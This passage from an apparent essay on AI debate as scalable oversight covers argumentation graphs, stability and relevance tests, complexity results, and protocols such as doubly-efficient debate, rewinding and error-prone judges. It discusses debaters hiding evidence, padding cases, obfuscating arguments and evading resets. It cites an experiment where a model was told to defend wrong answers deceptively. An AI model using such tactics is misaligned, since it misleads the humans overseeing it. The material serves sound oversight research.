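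Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*, look for the closest alternative labelling in which a chosen argument has a different status. Grounded semantics gives only one labelling, so there is no alternative to find. Under preferred semantics, with e back in the graph, the alternative to Bob's position is Alice's, which differs on a, b, c, d and e. This list of changes is accurate, but it does not show that four of the five follow from whether the code releases the lock early.

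### Stability in use at the Dutch police

The Dutch police have used stability since September 2019 to decide when to stop asking questions. Their system handles reports of online trade fraud, such as a web shop that takes payment and sends nothing. *Estimating Stability for Efficient Argument-based Inquiry* (Odekerken, Borg and Bex, 2020) puts the number of complaints at 40,000 a year. Hundreds of people use the system every day.

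A complainant describes what happened in their own words. The system extracts basic facts, such as whether the person paid, and asks them to confirm these. It then builds arguments from the facts and a set of legal rules. In a simplified version of the rules, a case counts as fraud if the complainant paid, received nothing and was deceived, and a fake tracking number counts as deception. The system keeps asking questions as long as further answers could change the status of the fraud claim, then gives its advice. Under the simplified rules, someone who received the product doesn't need to answer questions about tracking numbers.

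An exact check for stability could take too long, so Odekerken and colleagues use a faster approximation. It can miss some stable claims, but it never labels an unstable claim as stable. Its mistakes therefore lead to unnecessary questions rather than to stopping too early, which would also be the worse mistake for a judge.

The stakes of each decision are low. According to the Algorithm Register's *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*, the Dutch government's public description of the tool, complainants can ignore the advice and the police process every report regardless. The description also mentions independent research into how easy the tool is to understand and use, but that research is not evidence that stability leads to better decisions.

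The intake system shows that a stability check can run at scale on information people supply in ordinary language. It is much weaker evidence about disputes between AI debaters. The police wrote the rules in advance, and the complainant does not contest them. The system treats a confirmed observation as a fact that no argument can attack, whereas a debater may attack almost anything. The list of facts it might still receive is also fixed, and stability means only that nothing on that list could change the result. An AI debater can invent a new argument after the graph is finished and make a stable status unstable.

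An overseer could reduce this last problem by setting a deadline for new arguments before running the test. Without a deadline, Alice could wait until the judge finds the early release and then produce another lock.

Debaters could also use the test themselves. Odekerken points out that participants in a persuasion dialogue can choose the updates that are relevant to getting their own opinion accepted. For example, a debater losing on d could dispute other claims until it found one that was relevant and very hard to check. Commitment stores offer some protection, because they stop Bob from disputing h after he has conceded it, but not from disputing something he has never accepted.

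Another police system, which helps a human analyst decide whether a web shop is honest, is closer to the judge's position. It is one of four police applications described in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2024). Odekerken's *Justification, Stability and Relevance for Transparent and Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Decision Support* sets out the general procedure. The system gives its current advice, checks whether that advice is stable and, if it isn't, lists the relevant uncertainties. The analyst investigates some of them and enters the findings, and the cycle repeats until the advice is stable or the analyst chooses to stop. A judge of AI debaters could follow the same cycle, but the debaters, unlike the web shop, may argue back while the judge investigates.

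### Asking the models to name the crux

It would be much simpler to ask the debaters what their disagreement depends on, as Jiang and colleagues' protocol does. Nobody has to draw a graph or choose a semantics, and the models can use all their knowledge of the subject. A program that uses only the arrows in a graph can't take into account that the test suite is three years old unless someone adds that as an argument.

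The outcome may not depend on the crux that the models name. If both models wrongly said that the patch dispute was about old clients, the judge could not easily detect the mistake. With a graph, the judge can see why d matters. Odekerken suggests explaining relevance by showing the main argument's status with and without the uncertain part. For d, this means showing two graphs that differ in one argument and lead to opposite verdicts.

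However, the relevance test can fail if the model or person who drew the graph made a mistake. If the arrow from d to c is missing, for example, neither disputed claim passes the test. Debaters asked to name a crux would make different mistakes, so their answer could be compared with the test's result. They could name a crux before they see the graph, and a program could then test whether it is relevant. If they name d and the program finds it irrelevant, someone should look for a missing arrow. This combination is a proposal, and agreement between the two methods would not prove that either was right, especially if the same model named the crux and drew the graph.

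### Choosing the claim that the judge can check

None of the formal tests accounts for how hard a claim is for the judge to check. The relevance test doesn't distinguish a claim that takes a minute to look up from one that takes a month in a laboratory. Searching for the smallest set of claims can be worse, because it selects one claim that the judge can't check over two that the judge can check. The overseer therefore also has to rank the relevant claims by how reliably and easily the judge can settle them.

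The overseer should consider how reliably the judge can assess a claim before considering how much effort it takes to check. In the patch graph, if the arrows are right, the verdict is correct exactly when the judge is correct about d. A judge who misreads this kind of code three times in ten will reach the wrong verdict just as often, and the formal calculation will make the verdict look more certain than it is. The overseer could set a minimum accuracy, remove the claims that fall below it, and rank the rest by the effort needed to check them.

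In the dispute about two locks, the order in which the judge checks them can greatly affect the expected time. Suppose the judge needs 5 minutes to check the original lock and 120 minutes to check the database lock, and each has a 50% chance of working, independently of the other. A judge who starts with the original lock has a 50% chance of being able to stop after 5 minutes, so the expected time is 5 + 0.5 × 120 = 65 minutes. Starting with the database lock takes 120 + 0.5 × 5 = 122.5 minutes on average.

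More generally, when any one of several independent checks could end the investigation, the judge should divide the effort each check takes by the chance that it will end the investigation, and start with the check that has the lowest ratio. This rule would not help with the date formats, because the judge must make both checks. For larger graphs, some solvers that find smallest diagnoses can also assign a weight to each argument. If the weight is the effort needed to check the argument, such a solver would search for the set of claims that could reverse a rejection and takes the least effort to check, instead of the smallest set.

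Debaters shouldn't estimate how much effort each check takes or how accurately the judge will perform it, because a debater who expects to lose a check has a reason to call it difficult. The overseer could instead record how accurately the judge performs different kinds of check, such as reading a few lines of code or searching a log, on questions with known answers.

The debaters can still make a check easier. Bob could point to the exact lines where the code releases the lock, much as Michael and colleagues let their debaters reveal short verified quotations. He has good reason to do so if he is right. If Alice is wrong, she may prefer to hide those lines among hundreds of others, so the judge should be able to ask either debater for a specific passage.

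If the judge can't read code, d is still the crux, but the judge can no longer check it. The judge might instead run the program and have two users save data at the same moment. If data disappeared, that would confirm Bob's objection without anyone reading the code. If nothing disappeared, Alice could still be wrong, because the fault might occur only once in a thousand attempts.

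## What the computation costs, and who pays

The judge's time is the scarcest resource in the procedure, but the procedure also takes computation. The debaters have to find the arguments, and then a program has to work out which arguments stand and which uncertainties are relevant. Several of these tasks are hard in the worst case. Whether that matters depends on how large real disputes are and on who does the work.

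### How hard each question is

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as its square. A problem is in NP if every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, however long the proof takes to find. The usual example is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some setting of a logical formula's variables to true or false makes the formula true. Checking one setting is quick, but n variables have 2ⁿ settings. A problem is in coNP if every no answer has a short proof of this kind. An example is deciding whether a formula is false under every setting, since a single setting that makes it true proves that the answer is no.

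NP and coNP form the first level of the polynomial hierarchy. A typical second-level problem is to decide whether a player has a move that wins whatever the opponent replies, and each higher level adds another turn. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem. Until recently, researchers often assumed the stronger exponential time hypothesis, which holds that a restricted form of satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case. Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that Anthropic and OpenAI have both disproved it, and that whether P equals NP is still open. The result makes no difference to an overseer for now. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive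 search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer.

The table gives the results from *Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks* on whether the main argument is labelled *in*. Each problem is complete for the complexity class shown.

| Question | Grounded semantics | Preferred semantics, sceptical acceptance |
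|---|---|---|
| Acceptance: is the argument in? | P | Second level |
| Stability: is it in whatever happens to the uncertain parts? | coNP | Second level |
| Relevance: can settling this uncertain part help make it stably in? | NP | Third level |

Computing the grounded verdict takes little time. The program applies the characteristic function until the result stops changing, which takes at most about one pass per argument. The largest of Cunningham and colleagues' parliamentary debates had 198 arguments. Even if every argument in it attacked every other, a laptop would need at most about a second.

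Checking stability is harder because the program must rule out every completion that would change the verdict, while finding just one is enough to show that the verdict is still open. Nobody knows a shortcut that always works. At a million completions a second, trying them all would take about a second for 20 uncertain parts and almost 13 days for 40.

Every relevant claim has a short proof of its relevance, which is one way of settling the other uncertainties that makes the verdict depend on that claim. Bob could supply such a proof for d, his claim that the code releases the lock early. No such proof exists for i, the claim that old clients use other code, but in general a program can confirm that none exists only by searching for one.

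Under preferred semantics, even computing the verdict is a problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The main argument is in every preferred extension if, for every admissible position, there is a way to extend it to include the argument and keep it admissible. Stability adds "for every completion" at the front, which merges with the existing "for every", so the level stays the same. Relevance adds "there is" at the front, which raises the level. This is another reason to take the verdict from the grounded extension.

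### Short cases are hard to find and easy to check

A judge who asks why an argument stands doesn't need to see the whole grounded extension. Labelling b in, c out and d in is enough to justify Bob's objection b. In general, a justification labels the argument in and all its attackers out, gives each of those attackers an attacker that is in, and repeats this for each argument labelled in until it reaches arguments that nothing attacks. Caminada and Dunne prove in *Minimal Strong Admissibility* (2020) that deciding whether an argument has a justification with at most k labelled arguments is NP-complete.

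The proof turns any satisfiability problem into an argument graph. The problem's formula is a list of clauses, such as "p or not q", that must all be true. The main argument faces one objection for each clause and one for each variable. Each variable also has two replies, "true" and "false", which nothing attacks. Both answer the variable's objection, and each also answers the objection for every clause it would make true.

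With n variables and m clauses, a justification has to label the main argument "in" and all n + m objections "out". It also needs at least one reply for each variable, so it labels at least 1 + m + 2n arguments. A justification of exactly that size uses one reply per variable, and those replies satisfy the formula because they answer every clause's objection. If the formula can't be satisfied, any justification must use both the "true" and "false" replies for some variable, so it labels more than 1 + m + 2n arguments. For example, the contradictory formula "p, and not p" has one variable and two clauses, which gives a lower bound of five. Answering both clauses takes both replies, so the shortest justification labels all six arguments in the graph.

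This graph has no cycles, and its main argument is obviously accepted, because all the replies stand and together they answer every objection. The only hard part is finding the fewest replies that still answer every objection. Alice would have the same difficulty if she wanted to answer forty overlapping objections to her patch with as few test results as possible.

The overseer can leave the search for a labelled case to the debaters. A debater submits a case within a length limit, a program checks its labels in polynomial time, and the judge reads only that case. But a true claim may have no case that fits the limit, which would put the honest side at a disadvantage.

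Alice could also pad her case up to the limit. Caminada and Dunne prove that checking that a justification is as short as possible is coNP-complete, so a program can't always detect padding quickly. If the rules rewarded Bob for submitting a shorter version, the program could check his version as easily as hers. These checks cover only the labels, so the judge still has to find out whether d is true.

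### What solvers manage in practice

Worst-case results describe the hardest inputs of a given size, and many inputs are much easier. Programs usually translate the graph into logical constraints and pass them to a general-purpose solver. Niskanen and Järvisalo give each argument a variable that is true if the argument is accepted. Their constraints forbid accepting two arguments if one attacks the other, and require a defence for every accepted argument. A SAT solver then searches for values of the variables that satisfy all the constraints. Answer-set solvers work similarly but take logical rules as input.

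The researchers tested this approach on graphs from a competition for argumentation solvers, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. Finding a smallest explanation of a rejection is a problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and their method solved more than 80% of 211 cases. An earlier answer-set method solved about 40% when the explanations consisted of arguments and about 20% when they consisted of attacks. Finding a smallest diagnosis is only NP-complete, and it was so easy on the same graphs that the researchers switched to harder ones. The diagnosis results are also indirect evidence about the difficulty of checking credulous acceptance, because a diagnosis of size zero means that the argument is already credulously accepted, so a program that finds smallest diagnoses also checks acceptance.

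The best evidence on stability and relevance comes from Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information*. They ran an answer-set solver on the Dutch police's rules for online trade fraud and on artificial problems, with a limit of ten minutes each. They measured size in literals (statements and their negations). The police rule set has 43 rules and 60 literals, 30 of which are facts that the system can query.

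| Task | Police rules: average time (longest) | Largest artificial problems all solved: average time |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | 0.1 s (0.1 s) | 5,000 literals: 1 s |
| Stability, with ranked rules | 0.1 s (0.1 s) | 2,500 literals: 180 s |
| Relevance of one fact | 0.2 s (4.8 s) | 90 literals: 22 s |
| Relevance of one fact, with ranked rules | 0.4 s (13.6 s) | 80 literals: 21 s |

The exact stability check now outperforms the approximation designed for the police intake system. The approximation took 82 seconds on average at 5,000 literals, and it gave the wrong stability status for 69 of 1,689 conclusions in the police data.

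Computing relevance becomes difficult much sooner. Without ranked rules, the solver finished 46 of 75 artificial problems at 130 literals and only 13 of 75 at 150. Listing all the relevant facts takes longer than testing one, and both tasks are slowest when few facts are settled, as at the start of a dispute. Part of the difficulty comes from ASPIC+, where relevance is a second-level problem. The program must look for a set of findings that would settle the conclusion and then check that no further finding could change it.

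### Which graphs are easy

How the arguments connect can affect the amount of computation more than how many there are. In a graph without cycles, grounded and preferred semantics give the same single extension, so finding the preferred verdict takes no more computation than finding the grounded one. But stability and relevance can be hard to compute even without cycles. A modified version of Caminada and Dunne's graph shows this. Every "true" reply is uncertain and attacks the matching "false" reply, so each completion represents one setting of the variables, and the main argument is in exactly when that setting satisfies the formula. Deciding whether the argument is in for some completion therefore means solving satisfiability.

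The computation is easy when the graph is a tree, where every argument except the main one attacks exactly one other, as in the patch graph. A program can start with the outermost arguments and work inwards, recording which statuses each argument could have. The branches share no arguments, so it never needs to try combinations across them. It can also find the shortest justification this way, by choosing the reply with the shortest justification for each objection separately.

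If the rules require every move to reply to one earlier move, the debate starts as a tree. It stops being a tree when one argument answers two objections, or when whoever draws the graph merges repeated points. If only a few arguments are shared, a program can try every combination of their statuses and treat the rest as a tree. Two arguments that attack each other form a cycle, but the overseer can remove the cycle when one of them is a bare denial, as with d and e.

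For a dispute with tens of arguments, the graph computation is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. With one or two hundred, the grounded verdict is still trivial to compute and checking stability is probably manageable, but the search for relevant claims may time out if dozens of uncertainties interact. This estimate is rough because literals in a rule system are not the same as arguments in a graph. An overseer can shrink the problem first by deleting arguments that have no chain of attacks leading to the main one, and by testing only claims that the judge could check.

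Building the graph may well take longer than analysing it. Asking a model about all 39,006 ordered pairs of arguments in the largest parliamentary debate, one at a time and at one second each, would take almost eleven hours.

### What it costs to argue honestly

All these calculations start from arguments that somebody has already found. To study how much computation it takes to find them, complexity theorists treat debate as a way to solve problems. Irving and colleagues compare the number of statements in a debate with the levels of the polynomial hierarchy. A judge who works alone in polynomial time can answer questions in P. If one debater makes a statement for the judge to check, the judge can also answer questions in NP, the first level of the hierarchy, because the statement can be the proof. If an opponent replies, the judge can answer questions at the second level, and each further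 statement adds another level.

If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains the whole polynomial hierarchy, including everything in the first table, as well as perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns. The debaters repeatedly halve the calculation, as in the game about prime numbers. Alice states what the computer's memory contains halfway through, Bob says which half is wrong, and they split that half in the same way until only one step is left for the judge to check.

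This result assumes optimal play, and the judge's work stays small only because the debaters can do unlimited computation. For example, Alice might have to carry out half the steps of a 2¹⁰⁰-step calculation to state correctly what the memory contains at the halfway point.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) describes a protocol that also limits the honest debater's work. Suppose solving a problem takes T steps, some of which need human judgment, such as deciding whether a study has an obvious flaw. One debater writes out every step, the other points to one it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, which for a million-step problem is about twenty million, ignoring constant factors. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The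 number of human judgments stays constant however large T is, so a human rater checking a long legal contract written by a model would need to see only a fixed number of sentences.

People often disagree about such judgments, so a second protocol has Alice predict how they will split. In an example about whether caffeine helps students learn, she leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob challenges her, the overseer asks raters, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to her prediction.

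The number of judgments in this second protocol grows with the square of K, which measures how much a small change in people's judgments can change the final answer. K is about 1 when a single crux decides the answer, since the answer is then as uncertain as the crux. For a fixed K the number of judgments is constant, but it is large. With K = 1 and natural logarithms, the published protocol requires about 20 million samples of the challenged judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues were proving how the number grows and did not try to minimise it, but nobody could run the protocol as written with human raters.

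### How little the judge needs to inspect

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's share of the work by counting the bits that a judge must read from the question and the transcript. The paper represents a calculation as a circuit of simple logical operations, called gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the location of a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads that location, the gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, this takes log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 43 bits for a trillion gates. No protocol can do much better, because a judge needs at least about log₂ n bits whenever the answer depends on all n bits of the question.

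These debaters have unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for weaker debaters or real language models. Judges of real arguments also read sentences, which take more effort to read than bits.

Bob only has to point to an error here, and nobody has to draw a graph to test whether it is relevant, because Alice must get every step of the calculation right and any error is enough to reject her transcript. An ordinary argument can still hold when some of its claims are wrong. If any error lost the dispute, Bob could win by showing that Alice was wrong about old clients using other code, which has no effect on whether the patch is safe. A relevance test would rule that claim out, and it takes almost no computation for a graph the size of the patch dispute.

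All these protocols assume that one debater argues for the truth. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and uses a single model, which the verifier can return to an earlier saved state. The model commits to a full set of answers, and the verifier restores the same state before each question, so no answer can depend on the other questions. The method develops the idea behind Barnes and Christiano's saved copies of a debater, but it fails if the model can keep notes somewhere the verifier does not reset.

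In an experiment that used an image classifier in place of the human judge, the verifier queried the classifier a median of about 76 times. Doing the largest calculation directly would have taken 67 million queries. After a one-time preparation step, the verifier also saved time on calculations that would have taken more than about seven million queries to do directly.

The method works only for robust calculations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the answers are wrong. A dispute with a crux lacks this robustness. If the verdict depends on one judgment out of a thousand, the calculation tolerates errors in less than a thousandth of the answers. The number of consultations grows in inverse proportion to the fraction of errors tolerated, so the verifier would need on the order of a thousand, and the method would not reduce the verifier's work. Rewinding therefore suits questions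 that rest on many small judgments, such as an average over hundreds of records, and searching for the crux suits questions that rest on a few.

### Finding the right attack

In the patch dispute, the hard part was noticing that the code releases the lock too early. Once Bob had pointed this out, a program could compute the verdict and identify the crux almost instantly.

Solvers can't reduce the computation needed to find such a flaw, because they search only among the arguments in the graph. Doubly-efficient debate limits that computation only when someone could write out the whole argument in steps that people could check, given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper that without this condition, a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument that would take the honest one exponential time to refute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*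 (2025) proposes a protocol intended to prevent such obfuscated arguments. According to UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, an agenda of open problems, that protocol requires one of the two players to have more computing power than the other, and the proof that a suitable player exists relies on an exponential-time algorithm.

The search for the right attack is therefore likely to be the step that limits the procedure, at least until disputes contain dozens of interacting uncertainties. Most of this work falls to the honest debater, who has to find a flaw that the other side may have deliberately hidden. An overseer with spare computing time should use it to give the debaters longer to look for attacks before the deadline for new arguments, rather than to analyse the graph more elaborately.

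## Putting the claim before the judge

Once the search has picked out d, Bob's claim that the code releases the lock before the write, the judge must check whether it is true. The judge needs the claim, a test that both debaters accept, and a short record of why the outcome depends on the claim. For the patch, these fit on one page. Bob points to nine lines of code, and Alice agrees that these are the lines that matter. If the release comes before the write, simultaneous writes lose data and the patch is unsafe. If it comes after, the program strikes out Bob's claim and the patch is safe. As with the search of the payment log, the debaters should agree on what each result would mean before the judge reads the code.

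The overseer also has to decide how much of the dispute to show the judge. A judge who already likes the patch and knows that the decision depends on nine lines may read those lines generously. Showing only the lines and the question about them removes that reason for leniency, but people who see one step of an argument without the rest make other mistakes.

### Walking through the record

The record could be a picture of the graph with a label on each argument, but a judge may not see why one label follows from another. Caminada's *A Discussion Game for Grounded Semantics* turns the labels into a conversation, the Grounded Discussion Game, in which a proponent defends one argument and an opponent raises objections. Caminada and Dunne describe a computer playing the proponent and a person playing the opponent, so the person can raise each objection and get an answer.

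| Move | Player | Meaning | When the player can make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has to be the case | Proponent | We must accept this argument. | At the start, or to attack the objection just raised |
| Can be the case | Opponent | Nobody has ruled out this objection. | Against the proponent's latest argument that the opponent has not conceded |
| Concede | Opponent | I agree that we must accept this argument. | After retracting every objection to it |
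| Retract | Opponent | I give up this objection. | After conceding an argument that attacks it |

The opponent raises one objection at a time, and must make any available concession or retraction before raising another. The proponent wins if the opponent concedes the main argument, and otherwise loses. The game ends when nobody can move. It also ends if either player makes a claim or objection using an argument that has already come up, because the proponent has the burden of proof and must not argue in circles.

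Suppose the judge has read the code, found that the release comes after the write, and struck out d. The program first claims that a, the argument that the patch is safe, has to be the case. The judge objects with b, that the tests never cover simultaneous writes. The program answers with c, the lock. With d gone, nothing attacks c, so the judge concedes c and retracts b. The judge then raises g, the old clients, and the program answers with h, that they are retired. The judge concedes h, retracts g and, with no objections left, concedes a. The game takes ten moves, two for each of the five arguments.

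If the judge finds that the release comes first, d stays in the graph and the program should defend b instead. The judge objects with c, and the program answers with d. The judge then concedes d, retracts c and concedes b. Since b attacks a, the patch is unsafe.

The program could also have defended a and lost, but losing one game doesn't prove that an argument fails, because the proponent may have played badly. Suppose Alice has two answers to d: her flat denial (e) and evidence that a second lock covers the write. If the program answers with the denial, the judge can raise d again, because d and e attack each other. The repetition ends the game and the program loses, although it would have won by answering with the evidence of the second lock.

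To avoid this, the program uses min-max numbering, which shows how far each result lies from an argument with no attackers. An accepted argument gets one more than the highest number among its attackers, or 1 if it has no attackers. A defeated argument gets one more than the lowest number among the accepted arguments that attack it.

| Argument | Without d | With d |
|---|---|---|
| d: the code releases the lock early | Not in the graph | 1, in |
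| c: a lock prevents simultaneous writes | 1, in | 2, out |
| b: the tests miss simultaneous writes | 2, out | 3, in |
| a: the patch is safe | 3, in | 4, out |
| h: old clients are retired | 1, in | 1, in |
| g: old clients break | 2, out | 2, out |

The program always answers with the lowest-numbered accepted argument that attacks the judge's objection. In the example with two answers to d, the second lock is numbered 1 and the flat denial 3, so the program uses the second lock. The numbers then keep falling until the judge concedes something, so no argument can come up twice. Caminada proves that a proponent who plays this way wins whenever the main argument is in the grounded extension, whatever the opponent does. The new game needs two moves per argument in the record, whereas an older game for the same semantics can need exponentially many. Finding the shortest record can still be hard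 in a large graph.

Circular defences also show up in the numbering. If the flat denial were Alice's only answer to d, the numbers of d and e would depend on each other. Caminada's definition would then make both infinite, along with every number up the chain to a. The program could answer the objection about old clients with either h or i, the argument that they use other code, since both have the number 1. It should choose h, because Bob has already conceded it.

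The opponent in the game can't ask how the proponent knows something. An opponent who can find no attack in the graph has to concede, so a judge who played before checking the code would have to concede d on Bob's word. The program should instead stop at any disputed argument that nothing attacks and send the judge to the agreed test. Caminada wanted to find out whether playing the game makes people trust the conclusions more. Increased trust would be the wrong measure of success for an overseer, because the game can be played just as easily on a graph with a missing arrow.

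### Random checks and pointed ones

The judge has only nine lines to read because Bob found the flaw. Without Bob, the judge would have to look for it. Suppose an argument has 20 steps, one of which is wrong, and the judge checks steps at random, with repeats allowed. Each check misses the flaw with probability 19/20, so n checks all miss it with probability (19/20)ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. Checking all 20 steps would be quicker, but even a judge who never repeats a step needs 19 checks for a 95% chance of finding the flaw. If an opponent can point to the flaw, the judge needs only one check.

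Random checks work better when an argument has many faults. If half the steps were wrong, checking five at random would catch at least one error 97% of the time. Random checks also don't depend on the skill or honesty of an opponent, who may miss the flaw, and there may be flaws that nobody can point to. But random checking, like rewinding, works poorly when a dispute has a single crux.

### Disputes that halve cleanly

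In refereed computation, two parties who disagree can lead a referee to the faulty step even if neither knows where it is. Suppose a company pays two contractors to run the same program, which takes a million steps, and they return different results. The company can't run the whole program itself, so it asks each contractor what the computer's memory contained after step 500,000. If the answers match, the contractors diverged in the second half, and if not, in the first half. This leaves a stretch half as long, with agreement at the start and disagreement at the end, and the company repeats the question at its midpoint. After about twenty halvings, only one step is left. The contractors agree on what went into it and disagree on what came out, so the company runs that step and learns who was wrong.

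This works because the contractors start from the same program and input, and their reports of the memory either match exactly or don't. Alice and Bob, however, may not share all their premises, and they can describe the same fact differently or use the same words to mean different things. An argument also has no halfway point that contains everything the second half needs. The objections about simultaneous writes and old clients are independent, so agreement about one gives the judge no information about the other. The chain from d to a is the part of the patch dispute that most resembles a computation, but it is only four arguments long.

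*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) applies the idea of a referee to a problem where evidence is expensive. Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two AI models better predicts how proteins interact, but confirming a prediction may require making the proteins and imaging them. Two provers, at least one of them honest, report the models' predictions and the true results for a sample of cases. If the provers disagree about a value, the researcher checks it and then believes whichever prover was right. In the basic version, this single check lets the researcher choose a model whose error rate is within any chosen percentage of the better model's. With only one prover, the researcher would need the true result in almost every possible case.

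A single check settles so much here because the researcher uses it to decide which prover to trust, then accepts everything else that prover reported. A judge who did the same after confirming the early release would also have to believe Bob about the old clients, and he could easily be wrong about them. Canetti and colleagues' guarantee requires one prover to follow the protocol throughout, but two debaters arguing about a hard question may both be mistaken. Checking a crux requires less trust in the winner, because the judge learns only whether d is true and takes the rest from the graph.

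### A judge who makes mistakes

All of this assumes that the judge carries out the check correctly. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc drop that assumption. They study a person who questions a single model about a fixed claim. For example, a conference organiser might question a model about the claim that a schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap, then draws requirements at random and checks each against the records. The organiser rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it after a set number of passes.

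Three probabilities determine how well this works. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, r the lowest chance that the person performs a check correctly, and m the lowest chance that an honest model gives an adequate answer. If these stay the same for n checks, the bounds are:

- chance of accepting a false claim: at most (1 − r(1 − q))ⁿ
- chance of accepting a true claim: at least (mr)ⁿ

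Both bounds assume the worst case. The first assumes that a badly performed check always lets a false claim through, and the second assumes that it always fails a true one. The first bound holds even if the model adapts its answers to everything that has happened so far.

Suppose a correct check catches a false claim half the time, the person performs 95% of checks correctly, and an honest model always answers adequately.

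| Checks | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 95.0% |
| 3 | 14.5% | 85.7% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 77.4% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 59.9% |

Each extra check is another chance to reject a false claim, but also another chance to reject a true one by mistake. If the person has a fixed amount of time, more checks also leave less time for each, so r may fall as well. The target for false claims sets the shortest acceptable review and the target for true claims sets the longest, so sometimes no length meets both targets.

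Zhang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a model's claim that A times B equals C, where A, B and C are 20 × 20 matrices (tables of numbers). The person can multiply A and B directly, which would expose any error if done correctly. Or they can pick a random column of zeros and ones, t, and compare A(Bt) with Ct, which takes much less arithmetic. If C is wrong somewhere, the two results differ at least half the time. This is because each wrong entry of C is multiplied by one position in t. Changing only that position from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results, so they can match for at most one of the two values.

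The targets are to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. Direct multiplication is the larger task, and the example assumes that the person gets it right 93.8% of the time, so it could accept up to 6.2% of false claims, which is above the limit. Five random checks with the same total effort accept at most 3.3% of false claims and at least 91.1% of true ones. Four checks would accept too many false claims, and six would reject too many true ones.

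This advantage depends on how difficult direct multiplication is assumed to be. If it were half as difficult on the model's scale, it would also meet both targets. No one has tested whether people can perform either kind of check this reliably.

Random checks alone don't work for a schedule with 100 requirements. If only one requirement is violated and the organiser performs 90% of checks correctly, the claim must pass 332 checks to keep false acceptances below 5%. The guaranteed chance that a true claim passes that many is practically zero. The organiser could instead draw one check in five at random and use the rest to follow up suspicious entries. Zhang and colleagues show that this keeps a guarantee, but the claim must then pass 1,663 checks, because only the random draws have a known chance of finding the violated requirement.

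For the patch, one correct reading of the nine lines settles d, so the only remaining source of error is the judge. The overseer can reduce that error by asking several people. If each misreads the code 10% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time. This lowers the risk of both kinds of mistake. Asking several people would help much less if they all made the same mistake, as they might if the code were written to mislead. Because of this threat, Zhang and colleagues require their value of r to hold even against a model that gives accurate answers in a form that is hard to check, so an average success rate is not enough.

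Their experiments replaced the person with a language model that could ask any question, with no prescribed checks. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about difficult science questions on which Sonnet was told to defend a wrong answer. Haiku accepted 6% of these answers, and 9% when Sonnet was also told that it faced a smaller model, though the difference could be due to chance. On a harder set of questions, with no instruction to deceive, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and only 25% of its right ones, so asking for more detail didn't help when the questioner couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one.

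### Judging one step at a time

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people can evaluate an argument when each sees only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a true or false claim about it, for instance that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Some participants then judged how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true, while others judged how well the quotations supported a single subclaim. The main claim passed only if every step passed.

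The researchers collected 2,722 judgments on 49 such arguments. People who saw only the main claim could not tell true claims from false ones. Combining separate judgments of each step worked better. It accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, so 69% of the verdicts were correct. But the researchers chose the combining rule after seeing the data, and two other rules gave 59% and 55%. Participants disagreed widely about the same step, so small changes in the rule changed many verdicts.

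Under one of the rules, nine false claims passed, and in eight of those cases the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, but the claim seems to follow from its subclaims, which were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading. The second expert could not point out the missing evidence, because the rules allowed only quotations from the review, and no quotation can show that something is absent.

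A judge of the patch faces two kinds of question. The first is whether the release comes before the write, which someone who knows nothing else about the dispute can probably answer by reading nine lines. The second is whether an early release really defeats Alice's argument about the lock. Ought's participants found it difficult to judge how one claim bears on another in this way. The judge should therefore see the surrounding arguments before ruling on an arrow like this one, and the debaters should be able to object in their own words. The factual check could reasonably go to someone who hasn't seen the debate, and the ruling on the arrow to someone who has.

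### Objections that linger

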